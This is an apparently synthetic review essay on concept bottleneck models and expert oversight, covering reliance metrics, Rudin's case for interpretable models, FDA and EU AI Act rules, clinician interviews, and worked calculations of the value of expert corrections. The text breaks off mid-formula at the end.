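# Interpretable AI models and expert oversight in high-stakes decisions: the value of human intervention and the risk of over-trust

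## What an interpretable-by-design model is and what oversight asks of an expert

A machine-learning model is interpretable by design when it computes its prediction through steps that a person can read. Interest in such models is greatest where errors can do serious harm and a professional is responsible for the decision, such as grading a damaged joint, judging whether a mole is cancerous, or deciding on bail. Many image-reading systems are deep neural networks, usually called black boxes because they turn pixels into an answer through so many numerical weights that nobody can follow the computation on a given case. With an interpretable model, the professional can check the steps and, in some designs, correct them. How much this helps depends on the person as well as the model, because the person may not make a needed correction, and readable reasoning can also reassure people about a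 wrong answer.

The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). A concept is a named, human-readable feature of a case, such as "bone spur" on an X-ray or "streaks" in a skin lesion. The model first predicts the concepts, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Earlier image systems worked this way but lost ground to more accurate neural networks. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of an ordinary neural network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

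### One knee X-ray, read and corrected

Their medical example grades osteoarthritis of the knee. The first part of the model, the concept encoder g, turns an X-ray, x, into ten numbers, c = g(x), one for each of ten findings that radiologists grade: narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer side, and bone spurs and hardened bone at four sites each. The second part, the task predictor f, turns those numbers into a severity grade from 0 to 3, y = f(c). The model is called a "bottleneck" because the predictor never receives the image, so everything it uses has to pass through the ten numbers.

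Suppose the encoder predicts a marked bone spur on the thigh bone, but the radiologist sees that the bright spot is an artefact of the image. She changes that value to "absent", and the program keeps the other nine values, runs f again and displays a new grade. Replacing a predicted concept value and recomputing the output is called an intervention. As an invented example, suppose the predictor adds 0.9 times the narrowing grade to 0.6 times the spur grade. With narrowing at 1 and the spur at 2, the output is 2.1, or about grade 2. Changing the spur to 0 lowers the output to 0.9, or about grade 1. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear predictor like this one, in which each concept has a fixed weight. Koh and colleagues' knee predictor is a small neural network, so the effect of changing one finding can depend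 on the other nine.

The edit changes a value inside the model and implies nothing about causes in the body. Correcting a wrong "swelling" value can improve a prediction of arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis. People can also move a value just to see how the answer changes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave each concept a slider that updates the answer as it moves. They counted a single move to near 0 or near 1 as error correction, and any other movement as exploration.

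All of this depends on the predictor using only the concepts in the bottleneck to produce the answer. Some networks predict concepts alongside the answer, so editing a concept doesn't change the answer. Others pass extra image information straight to the predictor, so correcting a concept changes only part of what the answer is based on.

Developers train the two parts in one of three ways.

- **Independent:** they train g to predict the recorded concepts from images and, separately, f to predict the answer from the recorded concepts.
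- **Sequential:** they train g first and then train f on the values that g predicts.
- **Joint:** they train both at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a weight that they choose.

The choice of training method affects what an expert's correction does. An independently trained predictor learns from recorded concept values, the kind an expert supplies. A sequentially or jointly trained predictor learns from the encoder's imperfect output, so a corrected value may be unlike anything in its training data. With a small λ, joint training can also shift a concept away from its named meaning towards whatever improves the final prediction, which is one source of the problem called concept leakage.

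Every route needs training cases with concept labels, which are scarce. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that labeling m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m.

### Other readable models, and explanations added afterwards

No single definition covers all interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) treats interpretability as specific to each field and describes interpretable models as ones whose form is limited so that they are useful to someone or respect what the field already knows. Three families of these models matter here besides CBMs.

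A points-based score assigns points to a few recorded facts and converts the total into a risk estimate. Rudin gives an example, produced by a learning algorithm, for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Earlier arrests add points, being 18 to 24 at release adds one, and being 40 or over subtracts one. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for a local-ordinance offence, has a total of 2 and a listed risk of 73.1%. If a clerk discovers that one of the arrests belongs to somebody else, the total falls to 1 and the risk to 50.0%. The correction works much as it does in a CBM, except that the facts come from a file instead of an encoder's predictions.

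Additive models, which are closely related, compute a separate contribution for each input, such as age or blood pressure, and sometimes for pairs of inputs, then add the contributions together. A reader can plot each contribution as a curve and see where it rises. Part-prototype models classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. For example, a model might find that a patch resembles one from a known malignant lesion. An expert can judge the resemblance poor, but these models in their usual form have no named value to overwrite, so experts have less they can correct.

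A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied after a model that people cannot read has made its prediction. It may be a heat map over the image, a ranking of influential inputs or a generated text. Rudin objects that the explanation is a second model and can depart from the first. In her example, heat maps mark nearly the same regions of one photograph as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". Researchers can also train a probe to read a concept such as "narrow joint space" from a black box's internal activity, but Koh and colleagues observe that it is unclear how to alter that activity so that only this concept changes. An expert who disagrees with the model about the concept therefore has no clear way to correct it.

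A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A highlighted route through a maze does this, since anyone can trace it. The full list of weights in a large linear model describes the computation exactly but does not help anyone verify the answer. CBMs fall between these two cases. A dermatologist can look at the skin and check whether the streaks are there, but a correct list of concepts does not settle whether the lesion is a melanoma.

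### The four things an intervention needs

A correction can improve a decision only if the expert looks at the concepts, notices a wrong one and supplies a better value. The model must then respond appropriately to the new value.

Inspecting a model's concept values takes time. The knee model has ten, and Koh and colleagues' bird-identification model has 112. People are probably most tempted to skip them when the answer already seems right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people who agreed with a system's conclusion scrutinized its reasoning less. A designer can reduce the work, as Skirzyński and colleagues do, by limiting how many concepts a person checks per case and directing them to those whose change would most affect the answer.

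To notice an error in a concept, the expert must be able to judge that concept without the model's help. Koh and colleagues expect interventions to be particularly useful where concepts are easier to recognise than the answer. For example, many people can see the colour of a bird's wing but could not name the species. A radiologist, however, can grade the knee herself, so inspecting the model's concepts helps only if it reveals something she missed in her own reading of the X-ray.

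The new value has to be closer to the truth than the old one, which is hard to judge when experts disagree. In the knee dataset, two radiologists read the overall grade, with a procedure for settling certain disputes. A single reader recorded every finding other than joint-space narrowing, so the "true" value of a bone spur is one person's judgement. An expert can also enter only the findings on the model's list of concepts. Koh and colleagues dropped eight findings, including cysts, because they were too rare for the model to learn, so a radiologist who sees a cyst has nowhere to enter it.

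Even when a correction is right, the model can respond to it wrongly. The predictor has to give the concept suitable weight in the right direction, so that confirming streaks raises the probability of melanoma. In the sequential and joint versions of the bird model, the predictor takes unbounded raw scores as input, so someone must also decide which score means "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They tested the effect of corrections by simulation, with no person involved.

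After all this the expert still has to decide whether to accept the recomputed answer.

### Trust and reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, describes trust as the attitude that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how far a person's decision moves towards the model's advice. Trust and reliance don't always go together. A nurse may distrust a hospital's alarm system but still have to act on its alarms, and a person may feel great trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them.

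*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the model's recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from the person's own initial judgement. When the two agree, reliance is undefined, because nobody can tell whose judgement decided the outcome.

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on the advice. The common scheme sorts decisions like this:

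| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table's over-reliance cell combines people whom wrong advice misled with people who had already chosen the same wrong answer before seeing it. Many experimenters therefore record a person's first decision before showing the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the cases where either the first decision or the model's advice is right, but not both. Over-reliance then means abandoning a correct first decision for wrong advice. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep a correct decision against wrong advice, and relative AI reliance is the rate at which they give up a wrong decision for correct advice.

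Scoring by outcome has a deeper flaw, which Fok and Weld illustrate with two loan applicants with identical files. The model gives both the same forecast, but one repays and the other defaults. By the table, following the model was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, though no lender could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person follows the model where it is *expected* to perform better than they would, and not otherwise. This definition is sounder but harder to apply, since it requires an estimate of how well the person and the model each perform on a given kind of case, and most experiments fall back on outcomes.

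The value of advice depends on which advice people follow as well as how often they follow it. Suppose, in the spirit of Guo and colleagues, that a person and a model disagree on ten yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in seven. Someone who follows the model in exactly those seven gets all ten right. Someone who follows it in seven cases picked at random has the same level of reliance but gets 5.8 right on average. Someone who always follows it gets seven right. If the cases contained enough information to tell good advice from bad, Guo and colleagues would attribute the random follower's whole shortfall to poor discrimination and the third person's to over-reliance. A warning to trust the model less might help the person who always follows it, but the random follower needs a better way to tell which advice is wrong, and readable concepts might provide one.

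Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking it oneself. It is one of several causes of over-reliance, since a person may check carefully and still lack the skill to see the error. In a CBM, people can accept a wrong concept as readily as a wrong answer. The outcome that matters is team accuracy, the share of final decisions that a person gets right with the model's help. Researchers call it complementary performance when team accuracy is higher than the accuracy of either the person or the model alone.

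### What each kind of evidence can answer

Scholarly arguments and legal texts establish what people expect of interpretable models and what duties their overseers have, but they cannot show that anyone can carry out those duties. The value of a correction can be calculated from given error rates for the model and the expert, but the estimate is only as reliable as those rates.

In a simulated intervention, a program copies the correct concept value from the dataset into the model. This isolates the model's response to the correction, but it assumes that someone has checked the prediction, noticed the error and known the correct value. Technical tests examine the underlying assumption that a predicted value represents only the concept it is named after.

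Experiments with people can test whether they do their part in oversight. Furby and colleagues distinguish "human-grounded" studies, which give lay participants a simplified task, from "application-grounded" studies, which give experts a real one. They ran a human-grounded study on blackjack and an application-grounded study on skin disease. Researchers can easily recruit hundreds of lay participants, enough to compare several versions of a model, but lay participants' behaviour is weak evidence of how dermatologists would behave. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Studies with clinicians are closer to expert oversight in practice, but they usually have fewer participants and use stored cases, with no patient waiting. Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice measure over-reliance directly. However, because the experimenter chooses how often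 the model errs, these experiments show how people respond to errors but not how often people will encounter them in practice.

Records from hospitals, courts and public agencies show what professionals do when their decisions have real consequences. The records rarely show what those professionals would have decided without the model. And when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether release would have led to a new arrest.

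## What scholars, regulators and clinicians expect of interpretable models

Rudin makes the best-known case that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that post-hoc explanations can misstate the model they describe, and that an interpretable model need not be less accurate. Her critics in medicine reply that a model's tested performance matters more than whether people can interpret it.

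### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it.

An explanation that matched a black-box model in every case would be a readable copy of the model and could replace it. A separate explanation must therefore differ from the model in some cases. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

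An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in US arrest data, so a second model could imitate a risk score by using race even if the score itself never does. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model of COMPAS scores with race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this was a mistake, because COMPAS may use race only indirectly, through age and criminal history, and the fitted model could not rule that out.

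A readable model also lets users see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who could see the inputs would see the omission and could allow for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73% if the mistakes are independent). A score with four or five inputs would have fewer errors, and a defendant's lawyer could check every entry.

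Most of Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes from tabular data. For example, a learning algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS.

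Finding a list this short is a hard search problem. The algorithm looks for the rules that minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take impossibly long, but CORELS rules out most of them mathematically and solved the Broward problem in under a minute.

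Rudin adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the benefit of reading a model. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the results let the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated. The most accurate models at the end of that process were simple.

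Cynthia Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that some applications may need a black box, though she had not encountered one, and that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from useful work. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) sets a stricter rule that developers should avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless they are absolutely necessary, and adds that it is unclear whether they ever are.

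The argument is weaker for images. Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible there without loss of accuracy, and her strongest numerical comparisons involve no images. More recent work gives her some support. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) built concept bottleneck models by starting from a black-box "teacher" and repeatedly adding the concept that best accounted for what the readable model was still missing. They report accuracy close to the teacher's on six image datasets, including one of skin lesions, and two text datasets. However, their method finds the concepts automatically and names them afterwards, and they advise that a person still check both the names and whether the model relies on a correctly named concept for the wrong reason.

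A CBM is also only partly readable. Its concept encoder is usually an ordinary neural network, so an expert can read the concept values but not see how the encoder produced them. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some X-rays and indicates the type of machine, not anything about the patient's anatomy. She says an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem. That is plausible for a model that lists "portable" among its inputs, but a CBM's encoder could treat the word as evidence of a lung finding, and the radiologist would see only a high value for that finding.

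### Replies that put validation first

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. A heat map may show which part of a lung influenced a model's output without showing which feature there mattered. Clinicians tend to assume it was the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi et al. doubt that current explanation methods can justify trust in an individual decision and prefer thorough validation, meaning tests of the model's accuracy on patients it was not trained on.

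London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that it would be a mistake to put explanation ahead of demonstrated accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear how lithium stabilises mood. Many treatments backed by persuasive theories have also turned out to be useless or harmful. McCoy and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Believing in Black Boxes* that machine learning in health care can be evidence-based without being explainable.

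The complaint about heat maps applies only to post-hoc explanations. A CBM gives a value for "bone spur", so the radiologist doesn't have to guess which finding the model used, as long as the value actually represents bone spurs. A points-based score requires even less guessing.

Every model needs validation, because readable rules can be wrong and a list of sensible-looking concepts is no evidence that the answer is accurate. Rudin can accept this, since she recommends an interpretable model only where it performs as well as the black box, and establishing that requires testing both. London's objection therefore applies to anyone who would give up accuracy for readability, but not to Rudin's rule where the two models perform equally well. The main disagreement is about how often that happens. Rudin has good evidence that it does on tables of criminal records, but on medical images the answer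 depends on the task and on whether suitable concept labels exist.

Validation can miss a misleading pattern in the training data, because test data from the same hospitals may contain it too and a model can score well by relying on it. Reading the model can reveal such a pattern, as it did with a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Validation also measures average performance over many patients, not reliability for the one patient an expert has to judge. A trial of the model alone cannot measure the benefit of letting experts correct it.

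### United States: reviewing the basis of advice

US law makes a professional's ability to review software's reasoning one condition for escaping regulation. In December 2016 Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must meet all of these conditions:

- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
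- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document. FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from earlier that month.

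The condition on images disqualifies most of the CBMs that researchers have built for medicine. FDA counts X-rays, pathology slides and dermatology photographs as medical images, along with any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose. Identifying abnormal structures is enough to make the software a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, gives FDA's example of a program that analyses the shape of a skin lesion to decide whether it is malignant. That program is a device, and making its reasoning readable would not change this. Developers can still sell such software if it meets the rules for devices.

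In one of its examples, FDA does not plan enforcement for software that takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a report with a recommended diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. If the software also analyses the image to produce those findings, FDA keeps it under oversight. FDA could therefore treat a CBM's task predictor differently depending on whether a radiologist or a concept encoder supplies its inputs. Even with a radiologist's inputs, the predictor would need to base its recommendation on well-accepted sources, and weights learned from a single hospital's data might not qualify.

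Strictly, software that gives one specific diagnosis fails the condition about recommendations, because FDA considers that it directs the professional's judgement. The agency nevertheless does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides for an FDA webinar, pair examples of this policy with similar software that remains under oversight:

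| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA keeps under oversight | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image | It analyses a medical image |
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours | Too little time for independent review |
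| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Too little time for independent review |

FDA divides automation bias into errors of commission, such as following incorrect advice, and errors of omission, such as failing to act because no prompt appeared. It reasons that urgency increases this bias by leaving less time to consider other information, so it does not accept that a professional can independently review advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision. A sepsis alarm, for example, counts as a device however well its output is explained. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), points out that FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. Covington also lists AI among the subjects the agency did not address.

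For decisions that allow enough time, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary, but FDA does not ask for a model that is interpretable by design.

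FDA does expect more than general documentation, however. One example in the Innolitics transcript is a program that uses the radiologist's report and other records to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and disclosed its overall performance. FDA still classes it as a device, partly because the professional cannot find out which variables most influenced the recommendation. A CBM could supply that information from its own computation. A post-hoc ranking of inputs might also satisfy FDA, despite Rudin's objection to such explanations.

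The condition concerns only what the developer intends and makes possible. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests, but the exemption does not depend on evidence that doctors actually review the basis of the advice or catch errors when they do.

### European Union: duties to oversee

Rudin raised a similar problem with European data-protection law, which she reads as requiring an explanation of certain automated decisions without making clear whether that explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's later AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by imposing duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices that use AI and some systems for policing and the courts.

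Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must also describe the system's means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a black box with good instructions could comply, and the article requires much less than Rudin's proposed mandate.

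Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A doctor who can reject a diagnosis has this power to override, even if she cannot correct the findings behind it. Being able to correct those findings through concept interventions would give her finer control than the law requires.

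Article 26 requires the deployer, for example a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It comes closer than the other two articles to covering what overseers need in order to intervene, since a radiologist without the time to check ten findings will not correct them. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and no rate at which overseers must catch errors.

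None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain tools for police and judges. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which in the Act's 2024 text include medical devices.

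### What clinicians say they want

Surveys find a clear preference for explanations. In *Physician Understanding, Explainability, and Trust in a Hypothetical Machine Learning Risk Calculator*, Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020) gave physicians a diagnostic dilemma and three versions of a calculator's output, one of them without an explanation. 88% of respondents preferred the explained versions. But only 170 of the 1,315 physicians contacted completed the survey, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. The explanations were also post-hoc, so the result doesn't show that physicians want models that are interpretable by design.

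Interviews give a more qualified picture. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in Australian intensive care and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Each warning listed the three factors that contributed most to it, according to each of two post-hoc methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the second method's factors did. For another patient, both methods identified the right sign but ranked it differently.

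The disagreement bothered the clinicians less than one might expect. Most saw the warning as a reason to examine the patient, whichever explanation came with it. Six said in some form that they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation, and a senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor. London's position is similar, but the clinicians were talking about an alert that prompts someone to check on the patient. A senior doctor said he would trust the tool to list the patients he should see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

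Clinicians still wanted explanations, more for complicated patients than for routine decisions such as allocating beds, and two thought junior staff needed them most. Seven asked for explanations that were simple, brief and optional. Six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. A model that required them to inspect dozens of concepts for every patient would suit these clinicians badly, but showing the concepts on request might work well.

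Twelve of the 14 participants linked trust to agreement between the tool and their own reasoning. One senior doctor preferred a method's factors because "it fits with my ground truth". That test is sensible when the doctor is right, but when the doctor is wrong, a model that makes the same mistake will seem more trustworthy than one that could have corrected it. Four participants said a plausible explanation might challenge their view as well as reinforce it. Another doctor worried that colleagues could trust a figure on a screen over their own intuition.

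Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less as clinicians become familiar with a tool. Their interviews are weak evidence of change over time. Each participant took part in a single session and none reported using an AI-driven decision tool at work, so they were largely predicting how their trust would develop. Eleven had used simpler computer-based systems, and three worked with paper charts.

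People cannot reliably say how they would treat wrong advice that they don't recognise as wrong, and experiments that include wrong advice often find that people follow it. Rahman and colleagues wanted to study disagreement between explanations, so they chose only cases in which the model's prediction was correct. As a result, none of the 14 clinicians had to decide how to respond to a false alarm with a convincing explanation.

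## How to calculate what a human correction is worth

When a dermatologist checks whether a model was right about the streaks in a mole, she spends time and may misread the image herself. Her check improves the decision only if the model misread the streaks and correcting the error changes its answer. The expected value of checking combines these possibilities into an average result over many similar cases. A hospital with reasonable estimates of how often the model and its experts make mistakes could use that value to decide which concepts, such as streaks, an expert should check.

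### The value of one check

Take a concept that the model has read as absent. Let p be the chance that it is actually present, and e the chance that the expert misreads it, in either direction. G is the gain in expected accuracy when she rightly enters "present", H is the loss when she enters it by mistake, and c is the cost of her time in the same units. Then

expected value of the check = p(1 − e)G − (1 − p)eH − c.

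The first term covers cases where the model missed the concept and the expert catches it, and the second covers cases where the model was right and the expert overrules it. If she agrees with the model, rightly or wrongly, nothing changes. G and H are zero when the new value does not change the decision, so even a likely error may not be worth correcting.

As an invented example, suppose a task predictor uses three signs that dermatologists look for in magnified images of the skin: streaks, a blue-white veil and an atypical pigment network. Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

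log-odds of melanoma = −3 + 3 × streaks + 2 × veil + 1.5 × network.

Log-odds of L correspond to a risk of 1/(1 + exp(−L)). The model detects only the veil, so the log-odds are −1 and the risk is 0.27. Because this is below one half, the model classifies the lesion as benign, with an estimated 73% chance of being right. Suppose there is a 0.30 chance that it missed streaks and a 0.05 chance that it missed the network. The table shows the value of checking each feature, assuming that the check is always right and uses no resources, and that the model's other readings are correct.

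| | Streaks | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds if the sign is present | −3 + 2 + 3 = 2 | −3 + 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Risk, and so accuracy of calling melanoma | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy of keeping the benign call | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Gain from the correction, G | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Chance that the model missed the sign, p | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Value of a perfect check, p × G | 0.23 | 0.01 |

If each check takes a minute, then for each extra correct decision the dermatologist spends about four minutes checking streaks or about 80 minutes checking the network.

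Now suppose she misreads streaks 20% of the time. When she sees streaks that aren't there, the call changes to melanoma although the risk is still 0.27, so expected accuracy falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and H is 0.46. The value of the check becomes

0.30 × 0.80 × 0.76 − 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.46 = 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12.

The value reaches zero when the two terms are equal, at e = 0.228/(0.228 + 0.323), or about 41%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 3% for the network. Checking the network would lower expected accuracy by 0.08 if the dermatologist misreads it 20% of the time.

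An error rate of 20% is not especially pessimistic. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists read 200 images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.45 for streaks, 0.42 for an atypical network and 0.35 for a blue-white veil. If each sign were present in half the lesions, and readers erred independently and missed a sign as often as they reported an absent one, their error rates would be roughly 16%, 18% and 20%. Real error rates could be higher, because readers who make the same mistake still agree. At the estimated rates, checking streaks in the example is worthwhile, but checking the network does harm.

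The harm arises because a CBM treats the expert's entry as certain. If she misreads the network 20% of the time and reports that it is present, the chance that it is present is only 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or 17%. That puts the risk of melanoma at 0.33, still below one half. A predictor that accounted for her error rate in this way would still classify the lesion as benign, so her check would not change the diagnosis.

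The expert may also accept the model's reading without checking it. If she does this in half of cases, the value falls from 0.12 to 0.06 per case. She also spends half as much time, so the value per minute stays the same, but the clinic catches half as many errors. Rates of intervention may also change with experience. Participants in the expert study by Furby and colleagues intervened less as the study went on.

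### When a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm

Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy as equally bad. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) shows how to drop that assumption. Someone who would have a biopsy only if their risk of cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, if a missed cancer is R times as harmful, the person should have a biopsy when the risk exceeds 1/(R + 1).

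With R = 4, the lesion in the example already qualifies for a biopsy at its original risk of 0.27. Finding streaks or an atypical network would raise the risk but not change the decision, so both checks are now worth nothing.

Checking the veil, which the model classified as present, becomes useful instead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the veil is absent. Without it, the log-odds are −3 and the risk is 0.047, so the patient can avoid the biopsy. If one unnecessary biopsy counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm at that risk is 0.95 for a biopsy and 4 × 0.047, or 0.19, for leaving the lesion alone. The correction reduces expected harm by 0.76 units, and a 10% chance of needing it makes the check worth 0.08 units.

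| Perfect check of | Value if both errors are equally bad | Value if a missed cancer is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks | 0.23 | 0 |
| Network | 0.01 | 0 |
| Veil | 0 | 0.08 |

The ranking reverses once a missed cancer counts as more than about 2.7 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues suggest that people's thresholds might range from 10% to 40%, or ratios from 9 to 1.5. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5% to 30%, or ratios from 19 to 2.33, for sending a sample to expert review or further tissue tests. Two patients with the same image but different preferences could therefore need the expert to check different concepts. A program that ranks checks by accuracy alone would direct the expert to the wrong concept for many patients.

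These values still depend on the model's other readings being right. Including the 0.30 chance of missed streaks raises the risk without a veil from 0.05 to 0.18, just below the biopsy threshold, and lowers the value of checking the veil from 0.08 to less than 0.01.

Valuing concepts one at a time can also miss useful combinations. When the model detects no signs in a lesion, adding either the veil or the network alone leaves the classification benign, but adding both raises the risk to 0.62. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore score sets of concepts by the chance that checking them would change the answer. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several other selection rules.

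### What the corrected model has to beat

The example compares a model's decisions before and after a check. A hospital choosing between a CBM and a black box needs a different comparison, because a CBM can improve greatly with correction and still be the worse choice. Skirzyński and colleagues measure this with

Gain = Pr(f(t(g(x))) = y) − Pr(b(x) = y).

Here g and f are again the concept encoder and task predictor, t replaces the values a person has checked, and b is the black box. The first term is the CBM's accuracy after correction, and the second is the black box's accuracy on the same cases.

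They applied the measure to drawings of fictional robots, which the model had to sort into two types by their body parts. Because they wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, they knew exactly which concepts mattered. They trained one CBM on the concepts in the rule and another on concepts that annotators might list after seeing a limited sample of robots. A program then supplied perfect corrections.

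| Concepts | CBM before correction | CBM after correction | Black box | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 88% | about +4 points |
| From a limited sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 88% | about −2 points |

Correction improved the second CBM slightly more than the first, but the second still performed worse than the black box. In the test set, 40% of robots had a type of foot that never appeared in training. A person could not report this foot because no concept covered it, just as no concept covered a cyst in the knee model.

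With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, the first CBM reached 88.6% after at most one correction per robot but only 86.0% when the expert could correct every concept. We would expect this pattern from the mole example, because an expert who often errs does more harm than good when correcting concepts that the model probably identified correctly.

A dermatologist can also diagnose the mole without any model, so a hospital should ask what the model adds to her unaided judgement. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value v of some information as the largest reduction in expected loss that a decision-maker could achieve by using it optimally. If H is what the human knows and A is the AI's output, the AI's marginal value is

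v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

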